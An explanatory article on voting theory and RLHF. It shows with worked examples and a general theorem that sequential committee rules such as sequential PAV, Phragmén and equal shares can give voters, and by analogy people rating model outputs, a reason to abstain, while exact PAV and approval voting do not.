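# Do sequential committee-selection rules give raters a reason to withhold approvals when feedback is pooled for reward models?

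## Approval ballots, committees and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. Committee voting is the part of voting theory about electing several winners, such as a council or a shortlist. Both use a fixed procedure to combine many people's opinions into one result.

Bullinger, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Participation Incentives in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that under most committee rules that fill seats one at a time, a voter can do worse by voting than by abstaining. In the worst cases, she likes only one of the winners if she votes and all but one if she abstains. Someone who rates a model's outputs might likewise get a model she prefers by withholding approvals. Whether she can depends on the rule that pools the ratings, how she withholds approvals (abstaining entirely differs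 from leaving a few favourites unmarked), and whether she cares about the outcome and knows enough to act on it.

### From judgements to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's request. They then collect raters' judgements of model outputs and fit a reward model to those judgements. This second model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of response that scores well.

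Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a score r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical assumption, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, that probability is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if A leads by one point and about 95 per cent if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write this as a sum of penalties. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))), which is close to zero when the winner has a much higher score and large when the loser has the higher score.

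In the last step, the language model maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. If the penalty is weak, as Halpern and colleagues point out, even a small gap between two scores can move a lot of probability from one response to the other, so a slight error in pooling the judgements may become a large one in the finished model. Raters' judgements reach that model only through the scores, and the reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig (2024) put this difference from ordinary elections at the centre of their comparison in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*.

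### Comparisons and approvals

A comparison is relative, and Lambert notes that the chosen response may just be less wrong than the other one. Many interfaces let the rater say how strongly she prefers A to B on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers often train only on which one she chose.

Approval-style feedback is absolute, meaning that the rater marks a single response as good or bad, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's answer. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, for example, trains a language model directly on these marks, without pairs or rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists approval and disapproval votes among the formats that developers could offer raters, along with rankings and numerical grades. In constitutional AI, where a model trains against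 a written list of principles, people could instead mark whether they agree or disagree with each candidate principle.

The committee rules below take as input whether each voter approves of each candidate. Pairwise comparisons don't provide this, because a rater who prefers A to B may find both acceptable, or neither. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come closer, but while a blank on an approval ballot counts as "not approved", a chatbot user who clicks nothing has provided no data. Whether that counts as withholding approval depends on how the developer treats the missing rating.

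Some feedback now comes from language models instead of people. In constitutional AI, a model reads two responses and picks the one that better fits a stated principle, and its choice replaces a rater's in the training data. The main attraction is lower cost (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025). In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert puts one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one label from a leading model at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal sums on the two kinds of label and compared the resulting models. Synthetic labels gave high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human labels matched them only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarisation they did not do so at any budget tested.

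Developers of the newest commercial models have not made public how they divide preference labelling between people and models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, reports that Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and later said that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data. That statement covers more than preference labels, so it doesn't show how many of them came from raters. Lambert thinks that the exact balance is unknown, that human data is still used, and that companies still regard it as a serious advantage. In some of the research he cites, people label the difficult cases and models label most of the data. If companies do the same, raters supply a small share of the labels, though perhaps the share where opinions differ most.

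### Ballots, profiles and committees

An approval-based committee election has n voters, a list of candidates, and k seats to fill. Each voter casts an approval ballot, which is the set of candidates she finds acceptable. She can approve any number of candidates and does not rank them. The list of all ballots is the profile, and the k winners form the committee. Candidates need not be people. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020), a textbook on rules for electing such committees, mentions search results, film recommendations and the computers that validate a blockchain. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using such rules to pick several answers to one question, so that a chatbot could list them side by side.

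Approval ballots are easy to fill in, but they don't show whether a blank means indifference or dislike. They also don't let voters express views about combinations of candidates, for instance that two are so alike that electing both would waste a seat.

The simplest rule is approval voting (AV): count the approvals of each candidate and elect the k candidates with the most. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, uses a very small profile to show what can go wrong. There are three seats and nine voters:

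- five voters approve {a, b, c};
- four voters approve {d}.

Under AV, a, b and c have five approvals each and d has four, so the committee is {a, b, c}. Five voters get every candidate they approved and the other four get none, although those four are well over a third of the electorate and want only one of the three seats.

Whether that is a fault depends on the committee's purpose. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) describes AV as a rule for choosing individually excellent candidates, such as the finalists of a competition. The result is fine for that purpose, because a, b and c are the three most popular candidates, but it is poor if the committee is supposed to represent the voters. A pool of raters can contain a minority with settled views of its own, and a developer who wants the result to reflect those views has the same reason to consider other rules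 as the designer of a parliament.

### Proportional approval voting

A scoring rule gives each possible committee a score from every voter, adds up the scores, and elects the committee with the highest total. Thiele rules, proposed by the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele in 1895, are scoring rules in which a voter's score depends only on how many of her approved candidates are on the committee. Each additional approved candidate adds no more to her score than the one before. Approval voting (AV) is a Thiele rule in which each approved candidate adds 1.

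Proportional approval voting (PAV) is the Thiele rule with gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A voter with x approved candidates in the committee contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x. In the nine-voter profile, {a, b, c} scores 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), about 9.2. The committee {a, b, d} scores 5 × (1 + 1/2) + 4 × 1 = 11.5. PAV therefore gives d a seat, because a first winner for four voters is worth more than a third winner for five. (The committees {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} score the same; here and below, alphabetical order breaks ties.)

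Finding the best committee under PAV is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. With 100 candidates and ten seats, there are about 17 trillion possible committees. According to Lackner and Skowron, the same hardness holds for every Thiele rule in which an additional approved member ever adds less to a voter's score than the previous one did. They also warn against reading too much into this result. General-purpose optimisation software routinely solves many such problems. Still, anyone who wants a guaranteed answer on a very large profile has a reason to look for a shortcut.

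### Filling one seat at a time

Sequential PAV is a shortcut that starts with an empty committee and, at each step, adds the candidate that raises the PAV score most. In the nine-voter profile, a takes the first seat, adding 5 to the score. Electing b next would add 5 × 1/2 = 2.5, while d would add 4, so d takes the second seat. The third goes to b. Filling ten seats from 100 candidates takes fewer than a thousand small calculations.

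Sequential PAV happens to choose the same committee as PAV here, but it doesn't always. Lackner and Skowron give a profile with two seats and 23 voters in which it fails to find the best committee: three voters approve {a, b}, six approve {a, d}, four approve {b}, five approve {c}, and five approve {c, d}. The best committee is {a, c}, which gives 19 voters one winner each and scores 19. Sequential PAV starts with d, the most popular candidate with 11 approvals. Adding a would then contribute only 6, because most of its supporters already have d, while c contributes 7.5. The rule therefore selects {c, d}, with a score of 18.5, because it never reconsiders d once d has a seat. Sequential PAV does always reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible score. Any Thiele rule has a sequential version. For AV the two versions coincide, because a candidate's value does not depend on who already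 has a seat.

Sequential Phragmén uses money instead of scores. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed it in 1894, a year before Thiele's paper. Every voter starts with nothing and earns one dollar per unit of time, and each candidate costs one dollar. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold a dollar, they buy that candidate and their balances drop to zero. Voters keep earning until the committee is full. In the nine-voter profile, the five buy a at time 1/5 and the four buy d at time 1/4. The five, who started again from zero after buying a, buy b at time 2/5, which completes the committee {a, b, d}.

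An equivalent formula makes longer examples easier to work out. A voter's load is the time of her last purchase, or zero if she has bought nothing. A candidate's supporters can afford it at time (1 + the sum of their loads) / (the number of supporters), and the candidate with the earliest time is selected next. After a is bought, the time for b is (1 + 5 × 1/5)/5 = 2/5.

Peters and Skowron (2019) introduced the much newer method of equal shares (MES), under the name Rule X, in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*. Voters get all their money at the start, k/n each, which is exactly enough in total to buy k candidates at one dollar apiece. A candidate's supporters split the price as equally as they can. Each pays the same amount ρ, except that a voter with less than ρ left pays all she has. At every step the rule buys the affordable candidate with the smallest ρ. In the nine-voter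 profile each voter starts with 1/3. The five buy a at 1/5 each, and the four then buy d at 1/4 each. The five now have 2/15 each, or 2/3 of a dollar together, which is too little for b. If seats are still empty when no remaining candidate is affordable, a second procedure fills them, commonly sequential Phragmén with the leftover money as starting balances. The five then earn the missing third of a dollar in 1/15 of a time unit, and b takes the last seat.

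All four alternatives to AV agree on this profile. The two money rules, Phragmén and MES, differ on a slightly more complex one, also from Lackner and Skowron, with three seats and eight voters: three approve {c, d}, two approve {a, b}, two approve {a, c}, and one approves {b, d}. Both rules first elect c, whose five supporters pay 1/5 each. Under Phragmén, those five then have no money left. The three supporters of b have spent nothing, so they are the next to reach a dollar, at time 1/3, and the final committee is {b, c, d}. Under MES, the two {a, c} voters still have 7/40 each after paying for c. They spend it on a, which lowers the highest single payment for a to 13/40, just below the 1/3 that each supporter of b would have to pay. MES therefore elects a, and the final committee is {a, c, d}. According to *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026), the main difference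 between the rules is that money in advance allows more purchases that are good value for the buyers, which leads to stronger proportionality.

### What the sequential rules guarantee

"Proportional" has several meanings in this literature. The weakest applies when voters fall into separate parties and approve all of their own party's candidates and no others. Suppose the parties have 60, 20, 10, 8 and 2 supporters and there are ten seats. AV gives all ten to the largest party. PAV, sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén and MES all give the parties 7, 2, 1, 0 and 0 seats, the same division as the D'Hondt method that many parliaments use.

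Ballots that overlap need something more general. Three conditions, each stronger than the last, do most of the work:

- **Justified representation (JR).** Take any group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common candidate. At least one of them must approve a member of the committee.
- **Proportional justified representation (PJR).** If a group is ℓ times that size and agrees on ℓ candidates, the committee must contain at least ℓ members whom somebody in the group approves.
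- **Extended justified representation (EJR).** In such a group, at least one single voter must approve ℓ members of the committee.

In the nine-voter profile, n/k is 3, so the four supporters of d are a large enough group for JR to apply, and AV violates it. The table lists the general results that Lackner and Skowron collect, and an exception that Peters mentions for small committees.

| Rule | Strongest condition it always meets | Computing the winners |
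|---|---|---|
| AV | none | fast |
| PAV | EJR | NP-hard |
| Sequential PAV | none in general; JR for up to five seats | fast |
| Sequential Phragmén | PJR | fast |
| MES | EJR | fast |

All three sequential rules are quick to compute, but their guarantees differ. Sequential PAV loses most of the theoretical properties that make PAV attractive, while MES satisfies the strongest of the three conditions.

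The conditions do not settle which rule is fairest, because PAV and the money rules have different aims. Peters and Skowron discuss an example that Phragmén published against Thiele in 1899. For five seats, three thousand voters approve a and four candidates of party B, while one thousand approve a and four candidates of party C. Sequential Phragmén elects a, three from B and one from C, which splits the four party seats in proportion to the parties' support. PAV elects a and all four from B, since that scores 7,850 against 7,750. PAV gives a first seat for C only half weight because C's voters already have a winner in a. Phragmén thought this a serious flaw, because it punishes a minority for agreeing with the majority on a candidate. Peters and Skowron see two ideas of fairness in the example, an equal spread of satisfaction under PAV and an equal spread of influence under Phragmén.

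Sequential Phragmén also has the practical advantage that nobody already elected loses a place if the committee grows by a seat. According to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016), Sweden used versions of both methods to distribute parliamentary seats within parties, and Phragmén's still has a minor role in Swedish election law.

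## The participation criterion and the rules that meet it

Proportionality conditions measure how well a committee reflects the ballots cast, not whether each voter benefited from voting. A rule satisfies participation if no voter can get a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly. A case where a voter does better by abstaining is called a no-show paradox. Voting theorists first found such cases in single-winner elections.

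### The paradox in single-winner elections

Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams named the no-show paradox in 1983, in an article on the single transferable vote (STV). Under STV, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest drops out, the ballots for that candidate pass to their next choices, and the count starts again. Hofbauer (2019), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, reproduces their example with 1,610 voters and three candidates:

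| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 419 | a, b, c |
| 82 | a, c, b |
| 143 | b, a, c |
| 357 | b, c, a |
| 285 | c, a, b |
| 324 | c, b, a |

Candidate a has 501 first places, b has 500 and c has 609. So b drops out, and c beats a by 966 to 644. Now suppose that two of the 419 voters in the top row stay at home. Then a has only 499 first places and drops out instead, and b beats c by 917 to 691. The two voters like c least, so they prefer the result when they stay at home.

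Researchers have often treated the no-show paradox as rare in real elections. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, found that it is common under STV when voters and candidates lie along a single line, such as left to right, and voters prefer whoever is closest. In one simulation, Mohsin placed five candidates on the line at random, 100,000 times, and checked for only one way the paradox can arise. It requires the middle candidate to beat the next one to the right in the final round, which happened in about 5 per cent of the samples. In about 19 per cent of those, voters at the far left could have elected somebody they liked better by abstaining. The paradox can also arise in several other ways, and it becomes more frequent as the number of candidates grows.

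In the 1,610-voter example, b is the Condorcet winner because it would beat each rival head to head, by 824 to 786 against a and by 919 to 691 against c. STV eliminated b in the first round. A single-winner rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one would have chosen b, and with three candidates or fewer, some of these rules also satisfy participation. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that no such rule satisfies participation when there are four or more candidates and at least 25 voters.

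The trouble comes from profiles without a Condorcet winner. A majority may prefer a to b, another b to c, and a third c to a. The rule must still elect somebody, and a few ballots more or less can then turn a different candidate into the Condorcet winner. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, give a proof of Moulin's theorem that needs only 12 voters. It starts from a ten-voter profile with candidates a, b, c and d, which is so symmetric that only two cases matter, a win for a and a win for b. The argument for a shows how the contradiction arises:

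1. Add two voters who rank a, b, c, d. Participation forbids a result that they like less, so the winner is still a or b. Suppose that it is a.
2. Remove two voters who rank b, d, c, a. Leaving must not help them, and a is their last choice, so a still wins.
3. Add a voter who ranks a, c, d, b. Her vote must not hurt her, so her favourite, a, still wins.
4. In the resulting profile, however, c beats every rival head to head, so the rule has to elect c.

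If b wins after the first step, a few more additions and removals lead to a similar contradiction.

Brandt and colleagues found this proof with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula's variables can be set to make it true. Their formula described a rule that meets both requirements. Because four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, translating the problem directly would need more than 400 billion variables for only seven voters, so they first searched among rules that depend only on the margins between pairs of candidates. They used the contradiction they found there to identify a small family of profiles, on which they could prove the result for all rules. For 11 voters and four candidates, the solver produced a working rule, a table with about 1.2 million entries. With four candidates, the two requirements are therefore compatible up to 11 voters and incompatible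 from 12 onwards, whereas the best earlier bound was 21.

The conflict disappears when preferences lie on a one-dimensional spectrum. Mohsin extends an earlier result to show that rules that elect the Condorcet winner never produce the paradox there. If a wins and some voters who prefer b to a stay away, their absence widens a's majority over b. Preferences of this kind always leave some candidate whom no rival beats, and that candidate cannot be b because a still beats b.

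Positive involvement is a weaker requirement than participation. It requires only that adding a voter who ranks the current winner first never makes that candidate lose. According to *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026), no method can satisfy even this requirement while always electing a Condorcet winner when one exists, never electing a candidate who loses to every rival, and keeping ties rare.

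Moulin noted that rules which add up points satisfy participation. Under the Borda count, for example, each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate she ranks lower. If her ballot changes the winner from x to y, she must have given y more points than x, so she prefers y. The same reasoning applies to committees.

### Participation for committees

An approval ballot doesn't directly show which of two committees a voter prefers, so Bullinger and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting the members she approves in each. If A is her ballot and W a committee, this number is |W ∩ A|. She prefers W to W′ if |W ∩ A| > |W′ ∩ A|, and is indifferent if the two numbers are equal. A rule satisfies participation if, for every profile and number of seats, no voter prefers the result without her ballot to the result with it.

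Group participation extends this to several voters who abstain together. A group gains by abstaining if every member finds the new result at least as good and at least one finds it better. The members' ballots can differ, and the only restriction is that somebody outside the group still votes.

Both definitions assume that a voter cares only about the number of approved winners. That is a strong assumption if she likes one approved candidate far more than another. Suppose four voters fill two seats under PAV, with ballots {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The committees {a, b} and {c, d} each give every voter one winner, for a score of 4, and every other pair scores 3.5. Alphabetical order breaks the tie in favour of {a, b}.

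Now a fifth voter arrives who approves {a, c, d}. She adds 1 to the score of {a, b} and 1.5 to that of {c, d}, so {c, d} wins by 5.5 to 5. She has gone from one approved winner to two, and by the definition she is better off. But suppose that a is worth ten to her, while c and d are worth one each. Voting has then taken her from ten to two. A rater who finds three answers acceptable but thinks that one of them really matters could be in this position. (She could also keep a by approving a alone, since PAV is open to dropped approvals.)

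The example doesn't depend on the tie. Suppose there are three copies of each of the four ballots, plus a voter who approves only a, and three voters with the ballot {a, c, d} decide together whether to vote. If they abstain, {a, b} beats {c, d} by 13 to 12. If they vote, {c, d} wins by 16.5 to 16.

This cannot happen under AV. A rater's ballot raises the scores of all the candidates she approves equally, so none of them falls behind another candidate. Any of them who would have won without her vote, including her favourite, still wins with it. PAV guarantees only that her vote does not reduce the number of her approved candidates who win.

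Bullinger and colleagues let a rule return several tied committees, so the definitions also need a way to compare sets of committees. They use Kelly's extension, under which a voter prefers one set to another only if every committee in the first is at least as good for her as every committee in the second, and at least one committee in the first is strictly better for her than one in the second. She then does at least as well with the first set as with the second, however ties are broken.

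That standard is cautious and leaves many cases undecided. Suppose abstaining would give a voter two approved winners for certain, while voting would produce a tie between committees with one and three approved winners. Whether the voter would rather vote depends on how they expect the tie to be broken. Kelly's extension ranks neither result above the other, so the case does not count against the rule.

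In single-winner voting, the treatment of ties matters a great deal. Hofbauer reports that under Kelly's extension, some rules that always elect the Condorcet winner satisfy participation if they may return ties. Brandt and colleagues show that the impossibility returns at 17 voters if voters judge a tie by its best member, and at 14 if they judge it by its worst. The treatment of ties matters much less for committees. Bullinger and colleagues note that their results on which rules satisfy participation also hold with a fixed tie-breaking order and with several other ways of comparing ties.

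### The proof for scoring rules

Bullinger and colleagues proved that every scoring rule satisfies group participation. They define a scoring rule as one where the points a voter gives a committee can depend on how many of its members she approves and how many candidates she approves in total. A committee with more members she approves must never get fewer points from her. The definition covers AV, PAV and every other Thiele rule, as well as rules that divide one point per voter equally among the candidates she approves.

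Choose any group of voters. For each committee W, let

- T(W) be its points from all voters,
- G(W) be its points from the group,
- R(W) be its points from the rest, so that T(W) = G(W) + R(W).

Let W be a committee that wins when everybody votes, and W′ one that wins when the group abstains. The rule elects the committee with the most points both times, so

1. T(W) ≥ T(W′), because W has the highest total on the full set of ballots;
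2. R(W′) ≥ R(W), because W′ has the highest total on the ballots that remain.

Subtract R(W) from the left side of the first line and R(W′) from the right. By the second line, the right side loses at least as much as the left, so the inequality still holds: T(W) − R(W) ≥ T(W′) − R(W′). What remains on each side is the group's own contribution, so

3. G(W) ≥ G(W′).

The group's ballots therefore give at least as many points to the committee elected with its votes as to the one elected without them.

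Suppose the group had gained by abstaining. Every member would then approve at least as many candidates in W′ as in W, and at least one member would approve more. Under AV and PAV, each additional approved winner adds points, so G(W′) would be larger than G(W), which contradicts line 3.

Some scoring rules need one more step because an additional approved winner can add nothing to the score. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, for example, gives a committee one point from each voter who approves at least one of its members, and no more for a second. G(W′) could then equal G(W) even though one voter in the group had gained. But if the two are equal, lines 1 and 2 can both hold only as equalities. W and W′ then tie for first place whether or not the group votes, and a fixed tie-breaking order would choose the same committee both times. If the rule returns all tied committees, the argument applies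 to every pair of winners, so the set of winners is the same with and without the group and nobody can prefer one outcome to the other.

In the five-voter example, the fifth voter's ballot gives 1.5 points to {c, d}, which wins if she votes, and 1 point to {a, b}, which wins if she doesn't, so line 3 becomes 1.5 ≥ 1. The theorem guarantees that voting doesn't lower the points her ballot gives the winning committee, but those points match her own view of the result only as far as the counting assumption holds.

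The theorem has a similar limit for groups. It excludes plans by which some members gain and none loses, but not a plan by which one member gives up her only approved winner so that another can go from three to six. Under PAV, the group would lose 1 point and gain 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, about 0.62, so the exchange is consistent with line 3 even though the group would have two more approved winners in total. Under AV, line 3 excludes this exchange too, because each approved winner is worth one point.

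### Exact maximisation of a sum

Lines 1 and 2 hold only if the rule finds the best committee both with and without the group. Sequential PAV doesn't always do so, as the earlier 23-voter profile showed, so line 1 can be false. The argument then fails because it subtracts from line 1. Most sequential rules do fail participation.

A small error in the maximisation is enough to remove the guarantee. If the rule finds a committee within ε points of the best in each election, the same subtraction gives only G(W) ≥ G(W′) − 2ε. Suppose a thousand voters fill ten seats under PAV and the best committee scores 1,000 points. A program that stops within 1 per cent of the best score may be 10 points short, while one voter contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9 points. An approximation that is excellent for the electorate as a whole can therefore leave a single voter with no protection.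 Computing PAV exactly is NP-hard, so this is a practical concern in large elections.

The points must also add up across voters, because otherwise removing the group's ballots would not simply subtract G from the total. A rule that elects the candidate with the highest median grade does not meet this requirement. Suppose that two voters grade A "excellent" and B "good", two grade A "fair" and B "poor", and one grades A "poor" and B "good". The median grade is "fair" for A and "good" for B, so B wins. If the first two voters stay away, A's median is still "fair" but B's falls to "poor", and A wins. Those two voters preferred A, but their "good" grades for B raised B's median enough to defeat A. The failure comes from using the median, since the rule found the exact maximum both times.

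### Strategyproofness and participation constraints

Participation requires that an honest ballot serve a voter at least as well as no ballot, while strategyproofness requires that it serve her at least as well as any dishonest ballot, which is much harder to achieve. Hofbauer cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that every reasonably fair rule for picking a single winner from rankings sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. In general, neither property implies the other. Under PAV, however, an empty ballot adds nothing to any committee's score, so submitting one is equivalent to abstaining. If voters may submit empty ballots, a strategyproof version of PAV would therefore also satisfy participation. The reverse doesn't hold, since PAV satisfies participation but is not strategyproof.

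Besides abstaining or lying, a voter can tell only part of the truth. Brams and Fishburn, in a later comparison of voting systems, give an STV election with 21 voters in which three rank the candidates d, c, b, a. If these three submit the full ranking, their last choice, a, wins. If they list only d, b wins. Candidate b also wins if they abstain, so the two tactics work equally well here. Under PAV the two tactics differ in that the theorem covers complete abstention but not leaving part of a ballot blank.

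Hofbauer considers a failure of participation worse than a failure of strategyproofness, for two reasons. A voter who wants to lie well may have to search through a great many possible ballots, while one who considers abstaining only has to compare two results. Lying may also bring disapproval, which abstaining seldom does. The first reason assumes that the voter knows how everyone else will vote, which is a strong assumption in any large election.

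The participation criterion is different from the participation constraint in mechanism design, which is the study of how to set rules for people who follow their own interests. The constraint requires that everyone who takes part be at least as well off as with her outside option. For a paid rater, that option might be another job or an afternoon off, and a developer can meet the constraint by raising the pay.

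Paying raters does not fix a voting rule that fails participation. A voter who abstains still has to live with the winning committee, so the criterion compares the results with and without her ballot and ignores wages and effort. Under a rule that fails it, a well-paid rater can still get a model she likes less because she submitted her ratings. If her pay depends on submitting them, she has a reason to do so anyway, but she can still end up with the worse model. Conversely, a volunteer under PAV can be sure that her ballot won't reduce the number of winners she approves of. She may still decide that filling it in isn't worth ten minutes, because participation doesn't guarantee that her ballot will help, and one ballot usually changes nothing in a large electorate.

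## Why rules that fill seats one at a time fail the criterion

PAV satisfies participation because it compares complete committees. A sequential rule fills one seat at a time, choosing each winner based on those already chosen, and never revises earlier choices. A ballot that changes an early winner can therefore change all the later ones, sometimes leaving the voter who cast it worse off.

### An election with 18 voters

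Bullinger and colleagues use a small pattern of four candidates inside one of their longer proofs, and a slightly altered version of it makes a complete example. There are three seats and 18 voters, and alphabetical order breaks ties:

- four voters approve {a, b};
- four voters approve {a, c};
- four voters approve {b, d};
- four voters approve {c, d};
- one voter approves {a};
- one voter approves {b}.

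The table shows how much each candidate would add to the PAV score in each round of sequential PAV, first with all 18 ballots and then with one {a, c} voter absent.

| Ballots | Round | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | a |
| All 18 | 2 | – | 7 | 6 | 8 | d |
| All 18 | 3 | – | 5 | 4 | – | b |
| One {a, c} voter absent | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 | b |
| One {a, c} voter absent | 2 | 6 | – | 7 | 6 | c |
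| One {a, c} voter absent | 3 | 4.5 | – | – | 4 | a |

If she votes, the committee is {a, b, d} and she approves one member. If she doesn't vote, the committee is {a, b, c} and she approves two.

Her ballot ties a with b, and the tie-break gives a the first seat. Without her ballot, a would have won the third seat. Once a has a seat, the rule counts a's supporters at half weight. Four of them also approve c, so c drops from 8 points to 6. Nobody approves both a and d, so d keeps all 8 and wins the second seat. If b had won the first seat, the four {b, d} voters would have counted at half weight, so d would have lost points and c would have kept its full score. By putting a first, she takes two points from c in the second round, and her own approval of c adds only half a point there.

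The two money rules elect the same committees. Under sequential Phragmén with all 18 ballots, a wins a seat at time 1/9 and d at time 1/8. b wins the last seat because its supporters can pay for it at about 0.216, while c's supporters would need until about 0.243. Without the {a, c} voter, b wins at 1/9 and c at 1/7, because none of c's seven remaining supporters has spent anything on b. Candidate a then wins the last seat at 0.234, before d's supporters could pay at 0.252.

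Under MES, each of the 18 voters starts with 1/6 of a dollar. Supporters of a pay 1/9 each to elect a, and supporters of d pay 1/8 each to elect d, after which no other candidate is affordable. The nine supporters of b have 5/9 of a dollar left between them and the eight supporters of c have 7/18, so b wins the completion step. With 17 voters, everyone starts with 3/17 of a dollar and b is bought first. The supporters of a then have 148/153 of a dollar left between them, as do the supporters of d, just below the one-dollar price. Candidate c is still affordable and wins the second seat, and the completion step adds a.

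Under exact PAV, the same voter has a reason to vote. With her ballot, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} tie at 22 points, ahead of the other two committees at 21, and the tie-break elects {a, b, c}. Without it, {a, b, c} has 20.5 points and {a, b, d} has 21, so {a, b, d} wins and she loses c.

Sequential PAV elects a committee with the best possible PAV score when the voter takes part. If she abstains, it elects one that falls short of the best score by half a point out of 21, about 2 per cent, but that is better for her. Her reason to abstain therefore comes from the rule's failure to find a best-scoring committee without her vote.

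### The same failure without ties

The example depends on a tie for the first seat, but a slightly larger profile removes it. Suppose eight voters approve {a, b}, eight {a, c}, eight {b, d} and eight {c, d}, while two approve only a and one approves only b. With all 35 ballots, sequential PAV elects a first, with 18 approvals to b's 17. Candidate d is elected next, with 16 points against 13 for b and 12 for c, and b then beats c for the last seat, 9 to 8.

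If two of the {a, c} voters abstain together, b wins the first seat by 17 to 16. Candidate c wins the second with 14 points against 12 each for a and d, and a wins the third by 9 to 8 over d. Each absent voter then has two approved candidates on the committee instead of one. Sequential Phragmén and MES again elect the same two committees, and none of the three rules has to break a tie for a seat.

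Two voters must stay away in this profile because approval counts are whole numbers, so a single absence can turn a first-round lead into a tie, or a tie into a deficit, but not a lead into a deficit. With a thousand copies of every ballot, a leads b by 1,000, and 1,001 of the 8,000 {a, c} voters would have to stay away. In a large electorate, the failure therefore requires either a very close contest for an early seat or many people acting together.

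In later rounds the scores contain fractions, and one voter can reverse a clear lead. *Monotonicity axioms in approval-based multi-winner voting rules* (Sánchez-Fernández and Fisteus, 2019) gives an example with four seats and 19 voters. Seven voters approve {a, b, d}, four approve {a, b, e}, three approve {a, c, d} and five approve {a, c, e}. Sequential PAV elects a, b, c and d, in that order. In the second round b has 5.5 points and d has 5.

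A twentieth voter now joins and approves {c, d}. She doesn't approve a, so her ballot still has full weight in the second round and raises d's score to 6, which wins d the second seat. The third seat goes to e, with 4.5 points against 4.33 for b and 4 for c, and the last goes to b. Only d wins of the two candidates she approves, though both would have won if she hadn't voted. Sequential Phragmén elects the same committee as this rule in each case, with her ballot and without it.

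### The general theorem

Bullinger and colleagues proved that every rule of a very broad kind fails in this way. Their theorem covers any rule that adds winners one at a time, provided that there are at least three seats and that the step which picks the next winner meets three conditions:

- Standardness: the first seat goes to a candidate with the most approvals.
- Continuity: enough copies of one profile outweigh any fixed group of extra ballots, so that the extra ballots can only decide between candidates who were tied.
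- Concurrence: suppose that c and d have equally many supporters, and that d shares at least as many ballots as c with every candidate already elected, and more with at least one of them. Then d does not win the next seat.

Concurrence applies only to profiles in which nobody approves more than two candidates and all candidates have the same number of approvals, at most n/k. These restrictions make the condition easier for a rule to meet, so the theorem covers more rules.

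Any rule that meets all three conditions fails participation. The theorem also shows that, with k seats, there is a profile in which a voter gets one approved winner by voting and k − 1 by abstaining. For a ten-seat committee, voting reduces that voter's approved winners from nine to one.

The proof uses a larger version of the 18-voter pattern, with k − 1 candidates of type a and k − 1 of type b, all with the same number of approvals. Some voters approve two candidates, and these overlaps make the later winners depend on who wins the first seat. If the first of the a's wins it, all the b's win the seats that follow, and if the last of the b's wins it, all the a's do.

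To many copies of that profile, Bullinger and colleagues add four ballots: one for all the a's, one for all the b's, one for the first a alone and one for the last b alone. The first a and the last b now tie for the first seat. If the voter who approves all the a's stays away, the last b leads outright and every one of her k − 1 candidates wins. If she votes and the tie-break favours the first a, that candidate is the only winner she approves. (If the tie-break goes the other way, her vote makes no difference.)

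The theorem applies to sequential Phragmén, to MES and to every sequential Thiele rule except AV. It covers MES because MES elects the same committees as sequential Phragmén on the profiles that concurrence covers. MES can fail even without its completion step. That step decides the last seat in the 18-voter example, but Bullinger and colleagues point to another family of profiles in which the first phase alone produces the failure. At the end of that phase, one of the voter's approved candidates has been elected if she took part, and all of them have if she didn't.

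AV avoids this failure because it violates concurrence, since a candidate's approvals count the same whoever has already won. PAV avoids it by violating a different condition, standardness. Any committee rule can be described as filling seats in order if the first step can depend on the finished committee. PAV violates standardness when described this way because, in the 23-voter profile discussed earlier, it left out d, the candidate with the most approvals. Filling seats in order therefore does not cause the failure by itself. The failure comes from awarding the first seat on popularity alone, treating that choice as final, and then letting it change how every other candidate is scored.

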